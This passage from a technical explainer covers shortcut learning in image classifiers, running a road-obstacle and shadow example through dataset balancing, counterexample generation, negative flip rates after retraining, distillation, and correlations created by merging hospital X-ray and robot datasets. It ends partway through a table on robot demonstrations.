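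The results for ordinary training differ by 11 points between papers, so a gap of one or two points between fixes is weak evidence that one is better.

The link between difficult images and counterexamples also matters when a team shrinks its training set to save time. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on subsets selected from ten data sets. They measured bias as the largest value of P(cue | label) / P(cue), which is 1.8 for the road data and 1 for balanced groups. One of their difficulty scores was the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the right answer.

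Keeping only the 40% of Waterbirds training images that this score rated easiest gave a worst-group accuracy of 30.2%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 74.6% for the hardest 40%. In most easy images the cue agrees with the label, so keeping them makes the bias worse. A random selection that balanced the groups as far as possible did best, at 83.3%.

Selecting difficult images isn't a reliable fix, however. On CelebA, the easiest images gave 79.0% and the hardest 38.3%. When the researchers kept only a few per cent of a data set, the hardest images were the least biased selection but often produced a poor model, even when the groups were balanced. This may be because some of the hardest images have wrong labels or are too unusual for the model to learn much from them. Very small selections of easy images could give high average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy than a random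 selection.

### Changing the light in training images

Lighting augmentation needs no group labels, but the engineer has to know which cue to vary. A program multiplies each training image's pixel values by a random factor r, chosen without regard to the label. Suppose the average brightness is 120 for obstacle images and 100 for clear roads. If r varies between 0.5 and 1.5, those averages spread into ranges of 60–180 and 50–150, which mostly overlap, so brightness predicts the label much less well.

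This treatment leaves cast shadows in place, so the program has to add or remove shadows to weaken the cue. Suppose it paints a shadow on half of the images that have none, regardless of label. The share of obstacles with shadows rises from 90% to 95%, and the share of clear roads with shadows rises from 10% to 55%. The shadow rule's accuracy falls from 90% to (95 + 45) / 2 = 70%. Painting shadows only on clear roads would balance the groups sooner, but traces of the painting could become a new cue for "clear".

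Edited images can also provide the balanced set for last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which substantially improved its accuracy on new backgrounds. When they also included ordinary photographs, accuracy on such photographs fell only slightly. An engineer could try the same with images of obstacles and clear roads, painting many different shadows into both, provided the shadows look real enough.

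### Generating counterexamples

A program can also search for edits that expose a model's shortcuts. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a repair based on such edits, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) developed it further. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) works as follows:

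1. An image generator makes a small, realistic edit to each image that changes the model's answer.
2. A teacher, such as a person who knows the task, judges whether the edit changed the core feature.
3. If it did, the edited image gets the new label. If it changed only a cue, the image keeps its original label.
4. The engineer adds the edited images to the training set and trains the model again, repeating the process if necessary.

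Suppose the generator adds a shadow to an image of a clear road, and the network's answer changes to "obstacle". The teacher labels the edited image "clear road", which makes it a new counterexample. If the generator adds a box instead, the correct label is "obstacle". The edits have to look realistic, because faint noise can also change a network's answer without showing a person anything to judge.

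CFKD needs no group labels or list of suspected cues. It can work when the training data contains no counterexamples, because it creates them by editing images. Feedback accuracy, the share of edits that change the core feature, measures progress. A model that relies heavily on shadows should score low, because many of the edits that change its answer will alter only a shadow.

### Repairs with eight counterexamples

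Waterbirds has a fairly large validation set with group labels, which many real projects lack. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested repairs under harsher conditions, using nine versions of five image sets. In eight versions, the smallest groups had only 8 training images and 2 validation images each, out of 1,000 images overall. Every repair started from the same biased network, and last-layer retraining had to reuse images from that network's training set.

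Besides Group DRO, DFR and CFKD, the study tested two methods that first find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue. Both need cue labels for some images. The first, P-ClArC, replaces each image's value along that direction with the average for images without the cue. In the original two-feature model, this sets the shadow feature to 0, so an obstacle scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the model outputs "clear" for every image. Fine-tuning the later layers can correct this, but the earlier layers have to stay frozen. Otherwise, they could learn to represent the shadow along a different direction and undo the repair.

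The second method, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty, λ × (sensitivity to the cue)². In the two-feature model, the score changes by 3 for each unit of shadow, so the penalty starts at 9λ and disappears when the shadow weight reaches zero.

The table gives the average group accuracy, which is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, averaged over all nine versions. It also gives worst-group accuracy for one version in which the cue was background brightness. Methods that needed group or cue labels received the correct ones.

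| Method | Average group accuracy, nine versions | Worst group, brightness cue |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 1.8% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 68.8% | 4.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 50.3% |
| Replacing the cue's value (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 37.3% |
| Penalising sensitivity (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| Generated counterexamples (CFKD) | 84.1% | 88.3% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions, but Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, who wrote the study, had both worked on CFKD before. They also used a teacher network trained on balanced data, which an engineer with few counterexamples couldn't train. A person could act as the teacher instead, but would have to judge four edits for each image, which would take about five and a half hours for 1,000 images at five seconds per edit.

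CFKD also failed completely in one version, where the cue was a colour cast that differed between two hospitals' tissue images. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, while last-layer retraining raised it to 81.8%. The edited images looked plausible, so the researchers couldn't tell what had gone wrong. A colour cast resembles a lighting cue, so CFKD's success with background brightness may not extend to every change in lighting.

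Last-layer retraining did poorly mainly because it had no new images. Most versions used 32 training images that the biased network usually classified perfectly already. The one version with more data used 93 images per group, and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly before the repair. Retraining on them raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. The weak results therefore don't contradict the strong ones on Waterbirds, where the researchers used new images.

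Choosing the best settings was also unreliable. With only two validation images, accuracy on a small group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that is right half the time on the group has a 25% chance of classifying both images correctly. If an engineer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

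1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%.

In one example from the study, on microscope images of ovarian follicles, the P-ClArC model with the best validation score reached 76.6% in testing, but changing one setting would have given 81.1%. Validation scores were more misleading when the cue labels came from SpRAy, the heat-map clustering method, because some of those labels were wrong. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because the researchers had fewer settings to choose between and so fewer chances to pick a model that had scored well by luck.

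More validation images make measured accuracy more precise. The typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of images. For p = 0.8, this is 28 percentage points with 2 images and 4 points with 100. Engineers would benefit from collecting about 100 validation images for each small group before comparing many settings.

### Matching the fix to the data

| What the engineer has | Method | Cost | How it can fail |
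|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels for all images and many varied counterexamples | Balance the groups | Labelling, plus discarded images or new photographs | The network memorises repeated images, or new images bring another cue |
| Group labels for all images but few counterexamples | Group DRO with strong regularisation | Several full training runs to choose settings | It does little if the network fits every training image |
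| A few hundred new images with group labels | Last-layer retraining | Minutes of computing, plus labelling | The network may lack a good object feature, and later training can restore the shadow's weight |
| Cue labels for some images, including a few counterexamples | P-ClArC or RR-ClArC | A search over layers and settings | The cue's direction may overlap with useful features, and a small validation set can favour a poor model |
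| No group labels for training, but at least 100 or so for validation | Just Train Twice | Two training runs for each choice of settings | The first model may train for too long, or the engineer may choose settings by average accuracy |
| A known brightness or colour cue and no group labels | Lighting augmentation | Little extra computing | Cast shadows remain informative |
| An unknown cue, or no counterexamples | CFKD | An image generator and thousands of judgements | Unsuitable edits can leave the model unchanged, and the cause may be hard to find |

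## Why training again changes which images fail

Suppose an engineer trains the road model twice on the same 10,000 images with the same settings. Only the random initial weights and the random order of the images differ. Both versions might score 95% and still fail on different images. A new failure looks like a bug to anyone who relied on the first version, although nobody changed the data or the method.

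### Counting the flips

The negative flip rate measures new failures after retraining. It is the share of test images that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The positive flip rate is the share with the reverse change. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so two models with equal accuracy may have no flips between them or thousands.

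*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure and compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet from different random starts. Each was 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If the flips split evenly between new errors and corrections, replacing either network with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images. The measure remains standard, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to models that learn to withhold an answer.

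Two runs of a smaller network, ResNet-18, had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. The negative flip rate was 6.44%, or about 3,220 of the 50,000 validation images. If the two networks' errors had been unrelated, the rate would have been

0.6976 × 0.3029 ≈ 21.1%,

so the networks had most of their difficult images in common.

Better networks and more data reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them.

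| Update on ImageNet | Old error | New error | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random start only | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Larger network (ResNet-50) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Larger network of another design (DenseNet-161) | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% |
| Twice the images per class, trained from the start | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice the images per class, fine-tuned from the old model | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% |
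| Twice the classes, trained from the start | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

The DenseNet update corrected errors on 11.4% of the images and introduced new ones on 4.0%. Fine-tuning from the old weights helped a little, but the new model was less accurate than one trained from scratch. In the last row, both error rates cover only the original 500 classes, so adding classes made the model worse on those classes.

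More labels don't reliably reduce negative flips either. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) added labelled images in rounds and retrained each time. Accuracy kept rising on two standard collections of small photographs, but the negative flip rate fell on the one with 10 classes and rose on the one with 100. It also rose when some classes were rare in training but common in testing. The researchers suggest that the model overfits its few examples of a rare class, so its answers for that class change more from round to round.

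### Borderline images

Many flips are probably due to chance in training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on the 10-class collection, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage barely carried over to new images.

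Each test image behaved much like a biased coin. One image came out right in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Both came out right in 21.83%, very close to the 21.97% expected if the two were independent. If a share ε of runs gets an image wrong, the chance that one run gets it right and the next gets it wrong is

(1 − ε) × ε.

For the second image this is 0.607 × 0.393, or about 24%. For an image that every run gets right, it is zero. Jordan's figures imply an average negative flip rate of about 2.1% between two runs over the test set, although the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is only 0.15 points. Jordan also confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much variation as changing the whole random start, though this depends on how long training lasts.

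If retraining switched some models to a shortcut, their errors would be correlated across images. Suppose half of all runs used the shadow instead of the obstacle. Each of those runs would fail on all the images of clear roads with shadows, so any two of these images would fail together in about 50% of runs, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. In Jordan's test set, only five pairs of images departed from independence by more than 2%.

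Flip studies count every kind of error, and none of the results above shows that shortcuts cause most flips. Borderline images are the more likely source on an ordinary test set. Yan and colleagues found that a group of networks tended to be uncertain about the images that flipped, although flipped and unflipped images overlapped in uncertainty.

Jordan's result has an exception that matters a lot for the road model. When test images came from a different distribution than the training images, some runs really were better than others.

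### Why the shadow can come back

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) offers an explanation. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out images from the training distribution. Those models may use different cues, and the procedure gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 road images were counterexamples, instead of 1,000. A random test set of 2,000 images would contain about two. A model that relies on the obstacle and a model that relies on the shadow would differ by about 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. That difference is too small to detect, because chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of 95% by about 0.5 points on a test set this size. The training loss would also barely differ between the two models, especially if the network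 memorises the 10 exceptions.

D'Amour and Heller's team trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds (*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, 2021). The networks had practically equal accuracy on the normal validation images. The team then tested them on images altered by changes such as pixelation, motion blur, contrast and brightness. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on the normal images. A network's accuracy on one kind of alteration was a poor predictor of its accuracy on others. A larger model, first trained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

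The team also trained models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between seeds on the new camera than on the standard test.

These results show that the seed affects how well a model performs on unfamiliar images, but they don't show which cue the model relies on. Two of the team's other examples come closer to showing this. In text models, the seed changed how heavily the answers depended on correlations between gender and occupation. In models that predict kidney injury from hospital records, it changed the balance between signals from the patient's body and from how the hospital operates. The team didn't test cast shadows, but a road model trained on the imbalanced images could plausibly vary in the same way.

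Whether a fix survives a new training run depends on whether it is in the training data or only in the model's weights. If the engineer added counterexample images to the training set, the next run will train on them too, and relying on the shadow will again reduce accuracy. If the engineer retrained only the last layer, or picked the best of several runs, the fix exists only in that version's weights. A new run from scratch on the old images starts without those weights, and the shadow still predicts the label in those images as well as it did before.

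### Training the new model to keep the old answers

One remedy makes the old model part of the new one's training. Distillation trains a network, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Yan and colleagues adapted this into focal distillation, which puts extra weight on images that the old model classified correctly. For each training image, the new model minimises

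ordinary loss + (α + β × r) × D,

where r is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are. In the most effective version, it is half the squared distance between their scores. With α = 1 and β = 5, the new model copies the old one six times as strongly on images that the old one got right.

These are the results for the two ResNet-18 runs:

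| α | β | What the new model copies | New error | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | Only scores on images the old model got right | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | All scores equally | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5 | All scores, with six times the weight where the old model was right | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 20 | All scores, with 21 times the weight where the old model was right | 33.55% | 6.94% |

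The best setting removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. Copying only the old model's correct answers worked much less well. Yan and colleagues argue that the new model has to learn the old model's behaviour from all the images before it can reproduce the correct part.

Focal distillation sacrifices more accuracy when the old model is much weaker. In one update, where the old network was smaller and had trained on less data, it reduced the negative flip rate from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the new model's error rate from 23.81% to 27.90%, which is acceptable only if preserving the old model's correct answers is very important.

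Ensembles reduce flips by averaging out the effects of the random start. Yan and colleagues trained 16 ResNet-18 networks for the old model and another 16 for the new one, and averaged the scores within each set. The negative flip rate was 1.70%, and the error rate fell to about 26%. For example, an image that 80% of runs get right has a 16% chance of a negative flip between two single runs. If 15 networks vote, the majority is right 99.6% of the time and the chance of a negative flip drops to 0.4%. But running 16 networks takes about 16 times as much computation, which is hard to provide in a car. An ensemble also makes wrong answers more stable. If most runs rely on the shadow, the majority will reliably misclassify clear roads with shadows.

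A cheaper method averages the weights of the old and new models. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tuned the old model on the old and new data together, then computed

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights.

The value of α sets how much of the old model to keep. The engineer can try many values without retraining, and the result runs as fast as a single model. On a collection of banking questions, a model trained without the old weights had a negative flip rate of 3.0%. Fine-tuning from the old model reduced this to 1.6%, and interpolation reduced it to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.5%. On two other collections, interpolation more than halved the rate with no clear loss of accuracy.

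In the two-feature road model, suppose the repaired old version computes 4 × object − 2, and the new version has gone back to 3 × shadow + 1 × object − 2. If α is the old version's share of the mixture, the mixture has a shadow weight of 3 × (1 − α) and an object weight of 1 + 3α. It classifies all four groups correctly once α exceeds one third. Schumann and colleagues found that interpolation between real networks failed if the new model had trained separately from the old one, because a model with weights halfway between theirs performed poorly. They tested only text classifiers, so we don't know how well the method would work on road images.

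The newest of these methods, margin-preserving training, is for updates that add classes. A model's margin on an image is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. Each new class adds a score that the right class must beat, so margins shrink and small changes can flip more answers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant k to the scores of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose k is 1.5 and an image from an old class scores 2 for that class and 1 for a new one. The image is already classified correctly, but during training the new class's score is raised to 2.5, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

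On its own, this handicap makes the model worse at the new classes. The method therefore adds focal distillation from two teachers, the old model and a new one trained normally on all the classes. When an ImageNet model went from 500 to 1,000 classes, the method reduced the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%, with almost the same overall error (32.76% instead of 32.88%). Focal distillation from the old model alone gave a rate between 7.55% and 8.09%. The engineer could use the method when adding a class such as "pothole", but it has nothing to adjust if the model keeps the same two labels.

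### What the new model copies

All the methods that use the old model treat it as a reference, so its faults matter. In the two-feature road model, focal distillation with α = 1 and β = 5 can help or harm.

Suppose the old model is the repaired one and the new model starts to rely on the shadow again. On a clear road with a shadow, the old model scores −2 and the new one +1. D is ½ × 3² = 4.5, and because the old model was right, the penalty is 6 × 4.5 = 27. This penalty pushes the new model to copy the old one, which protects the repair.

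Now suppose the old model relies on the shadow and the new one has learned to use the object. On the same image, the old model gives the wrong score of +1 and the new one gives the right score of −2. The new model still receives a penalty of 4.5 for disagreeing. The ordinary loss favors the correct answer, so the shortcut won't necessarily return, but distillation pushes the new model toward the old model's wrong score. Setting α to 0 would remove this penalty, but it would also remove much of the method's ability to prevent flips.

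On the 9,000 ordinary road images, both models give a score of +2 to an obstacle with a shadow and −2 to a clear road without a shadow. So matching the old model's scores on those images alone would do nothing to preserve the repair.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) found much the same in real networks. They trained small "student" networks to copy a large "teacher" network that recognised five kinds of wading bird. In one version of the training images, a handwritten digit in the corner always matched the kind of bird, so a student could reproduce the teacher's answers from the digit alone. The test images had random digits. The teacher ignored the digits and was 97.2% accurate, but a student that copied only its outputs reached 45.6%, compared with 90.8% when it trained on images without digits. A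 method that also aligned the student's internal features with the teacher's reached 86.4%, but only 66.9% and 58.3% with two other pairs of networks.

Even when the training data includes some counterexamples, a debiased teacher may not be enough to debias the student. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, used a Waterbirds teacher with a worst-group accuracy of 90.8%. A smaller student trained without the teacher reached 33.8%. Training with equal weight on the labels and the teacher's outputs raised this to 67.9%, and using only the teacher's outputs raised it to 84.9%. Their own method, which copied the teacher's last layer into the student and put extra weight on likely counterexamples, reached 87.5%. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, also found that students tended to be more biased than their teachers.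 The gap was smaller when the two networks were similar in size, and starting the student from the teacher's weights helped. This is fairly good news for retraining, because the old and new models are often the same size.

Robustness to lighting changes can pass from one model to another. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher model on images with randomly altered brightness and colour, and trained student models without those alterations. When they altered the test images in the same way, a student trained without a teacher gave the same answer as before the change 71.3% of the time, compared with 82.1% for a student trained to copy the teacher's outputs. Most of this benefit seems to come from the alterations in the teacher's training, since a teacher trained without them helped considerably less.

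Distillation also passes on a teacher's faults. Ojha and colleagues found that images designed to fool a teacher also fooled its students more often than they fooled independently trained networks, and that a student could pick up an unfair teacher's biases. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) found that students matched their teacher's biases more closely at a higher "temperature", a setting that softens the teacher's probabilities before the student copies them. Yan and colleagues found that the version of focal distillation that compares probabilities reduced flips effectively only at a very high temperature, around 100. The temperature that best preserves old answers may therefore also best preserve old biases, though neither paper tested both effects together.

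The engineer should therefore measure the old model's accuracy on each group before using it as a teacher, and include counterexamples in the distillation images. If the old model is accurate on most groups but fails on clear roads with shadows, the new model can be trained to copy it less on that group. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) found that students could amplify a teacher's errors on some groups of images. Reducing the teacher's influence where it was unreliable improved accuracy on those groups and kept the overall benefit of distillation.

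## When new data bring a new correlation

Keeping the counterexample images in the training set protects a repair from the next training run, but not from the next delivery of data. Suppose the engineer has balanced the 10,000 road images, with 2,500 in each group, so that the shadow rule scores 50%. The team then adds 40,000 new images in which shadow and obstacle agree 95% of the time. On the combined set, the rule's accuracy is

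(0.50 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 40,000) / 50,000 = 43,000 / 50,000 = 86%.

The share of counterexamples has fallen from 50% to 14%, even though all the old images remain and the number of counterexamples has risen from 5,000 to 7,000. The average loss depends on this share. In the earlier logistic regression, with a shadow feature of size 3, the gradient for the shadow weight at the first step would be zero on balanced images. On the combined set, its magnitude is ½ × 3 × (0.86 − 0.14) = 1.08, about twice the 0.5 for the core weight.

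In this case the new batch already contained the correlation. Merging can also create a correlation that neither batch contains.

### A correlation from two clean batches

Suppose 10,000 images come from a test track, where a crew staged obstacles in 90% of the scenes and the sun shone in 90%. Another 10,000 come from city driving in a grey month, with obstacles in 10% and sun in 10%. Within each batch, sun and obstacles are unrelated.

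| | Obstacle, sunny | Obstacle, overcast | Clear, sunny | Clear, overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | 8,100 | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| City | 100 | 900 | 900 | 8,100 |
| Merged | 8,200 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 8,200 |

On the track, 90% of the sunny images and 90% of the overcast ones show an obstacle, so the lighting doesn't help predict whether an obstacle is present. In the city, both figures are 10%. In the merged set, 82% of the sunny images show an obstacle, against 18% of the overcast ones.

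A standard identity, the law of total covariance, gives the size of the effect. Let the link between obstacle and sun be P(obstacle and sun) − P(obstacle) × P(sun), which is zero when the two are unrelated and can't exceed 0.25. After merging,

link = average link within the batches + w(1 − w) × (difference in obstacle rate) × (difference in sun rate),

where w is one batch's share of the images. Here that is 0 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. The last term disappears if the batches have the same obstacle rate or the same share of sunny images, so the engineer only has to equalise one of them.

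The source of an image can also be a cue. If a network can tell the track camera from the city camera, the cue is in every image from one batch and none from the other, a difference of 1. Equalising the light no longer helps, and the correlation disappears only if obstacles are equally common in both batches. Hospitals that pool their X-rays have this problem, and most of the careful evidence on it comes from them.

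### One hospital or two

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public collections of chest X-rays, each counted here as one hospital and containing between 100,000 and 243,000 images. They used nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus a second hospital's. They then tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels make 108 settings, and they trained each network three times with different random seeds.

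The measure was worst-group accuracy, with the diseased and healthy images from each hospital as separate groups. The design favours the larger training set, because the test includes images from the added hospital. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). When the researchers cut the combined set to the size of the original one, accuracy fell in 51% of settings, so some of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more images.

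They attribute the harm to differences in how common each disease is. These are the rates for four of the labels:

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

Merging CheXpert and PadChest gives about 51,000 images with oedema, 98% of them from CheXpert. A network trained on CheXpert alone can't use the hospital to predict oedema, because all the images come from the same one. After the merge, a network that recognises PadChest images can predict "no oedema" for all of them and almost always be right.

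If a network uses the hospital this way, its accuracy should rise on diseased images from the high-rate hospital and on healthy images from the low-rate one. It should fall on the counterexamples, which are healthy images from the high-rate hospital and diseased images from the low-rate one. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy had fallen. In 44 of the 47, the worst group consisted of counterexamples.

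A change in the overall disease rate doesn't explain the pattern in the 37 declines well. Adding a hospital with few cases lowers that rate, which could make a network less likely to output "disease" for any patient, but this should cause more missed cases and fewer false alarms at both hospitals. The other ten declines may have different causes, such as hospitals labelling the same disease by different rules.

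The hospital was easy to detect. A network that saw only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an X-ray could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. Even when networks were trained only to recognise a disease, a linear classifier could identify the hospital from their features almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from the networks' training data. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease.

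Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, although the rates of both differ several-fold between hospitals. An enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so a network may gain less from using the hospital as a cue. For most diseases, the added data did more harm when the new hospital had a lower rate of the disease than the original one. Adding the NIH images lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of settings, compared with 33% for MIMIC-CXR.

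### Changing only the disease rate

Hospitals differ in many ways besides disease rates, but an older experiment isolated the effect of those rates. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used training cohorts with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 10,000 from the NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of each cohort, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. They then tested the networks on new images from both hospitals and on images from Indiana.

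The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | Same two hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the rates became more unequal, the network scored higher on an ordinary test and lower elsewhere. The loss is less well established than the gain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% intervals for the two scores there overlap, running from 0.55 to 0.73 around 0.641 and from 0.65 to 0.82 around 0.732.

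With the hospitals' natural pneumonia rates, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, a network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on the merged test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861. A test set that mixes sources as the training set does therefore hides the problem, so engineers should at least score each source separately.

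### Why balancing did not always help

Compton and colleagues also tried balancing the data by discarding healthy images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. This can waste a lot of data, since raising PadChest's oedema rate to CheXpert's would leave only about 4,700 of its 100,000 images.

In the 47 settings where adding data from a second hospital had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45, but the balanced mixture also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 settings where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful images. When the researchers held the amount of data fixed, balancing hurt performance in only 16% of all settings.

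Lost data is only part of the explanation. Balancing removes the link between hospital and disease across the whole data set, but the link can remain among images that look alike. Suppose a disease makes part of the lung one unit brighter, and hospital B's scanner does the same to every image. Images of healthy patients at hospital A then have brightness 0, and images of diseased patients at hospital B have brightness 2. An image with brightness 1 could show a diseased patient at A or a healthy one at B. A network that has only this feature must misclassify some of the patients with brightness 1, however well the engineer balances the data.

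According to the theory that Compton and colleagues cite, balancing can fail in this way when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. Their results give this a little support, though only from one disease. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital could be identified from the atelectasis networks' features with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other labels.

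### Robots trained on merged data

Robotics researchers merge data from many more sources. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of its kind in 2025, contains over a million recorded episodes of robots at work. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines 27 of its component sets. It also shows that when told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on the collection repeatedly tried to pick up a Coke can, which was a task from a different component set.

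The researchers blame the structure of the collection. Each set has little variety, because a laboratory usually films a few tasks in one or two rooms from fixed cameras. The sets also differ greatly from one another, and only 165 of 182,158 tasks appear in more than one set. A policy can therefore recognise the set from the background, which narrows the task to a few possibilities.

For two equally large sets with nothing in common, they express the strength of this cue as

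4 / (C + 4),

where C measures the variety within the sets. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the irrelevant conditions in each set. An entropy is 0 bits for a single value, 1 bit for two equally common values and 2 bits for four. With one task and one viewpoint per set, C is 0 and the strength is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. With four of each, C is 8 and the strength falls to 0.33. The viewpoint still identifies the set, but it no longer identifies the task within the set.

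Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this strength that reaches zero when the sets share all their tasks and conditions. That result doesn't hold in general. The track and city batches share both labels and both kinds of light, but merging them still produces a strong correlation. Sharing the same values doesn't prevent a correlation if those values are common in one set and rare in the other.

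The experiments don't depend on that formula. In simulation, the researchers paired one range of camera viewpoints with one group of object positions, and a second range with a second group. They then tested each policy with the pairings swapped. Widening the ranges, or moving them closer together, reduced shortcuts in all three policies, and success on the swapped pairings rose from zero.

More variety could also reduce success. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each of ten tasks its own, each viewpoint identified a single task, and one policy's success on new pairings dropped to zero.

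They repeated the basic experiment on a real robot arm with π0, a policy already trained on large robot data sets. In the fine-tuning data, two objects were always on the table, but each was the target in demonstrations from only one camera. The robot then attempted each task with the other camera, and people scored its behaviour from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (it clearly did the task paired with that camera in the fine-tuning data).

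| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success from the other camera |
|---|---|---|
| Two target objects, each with its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third target object with both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two target objects, plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

With ten trials per condition, these percentages are rough, but the improvement is large. The third object is the most interesting case because each of the first two was still the target from only one camera, so the added data contained no direct counterexample for either. But each camera now appeared with two instructions, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose the target.

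*APT* (2026) derives a bound consistent with this result. Ignoring the instruction raises the best achievable training loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. This increase is zero if every scene has only one instruction, and at most 1 bit if each scene has two equally likely instructions.

A comparable batch for the road model would include both labels from each source's camera and in both kinds of light. The order of filming matters too. In one robot dataset that Xing and colleagues examined, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it did not create a shortcut. In another, people moving around the laboratory changed the background while the crew recorded the tasks one after another, so the background became a cue for the task. A road crew that films all its obstacles in the morning and all its clear roads in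 the afternoon would likewise make sunlight a cue for the label.

### More data of the same kind

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether more demonstrations would stop a robot from relying on shortcuts. The robot had to put a named object into a named container. They measured how often it reached for a distracting object held near its wrist camera, and how often it lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing.

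| Training data | Success | Chose the distractor | Lifted an empty gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
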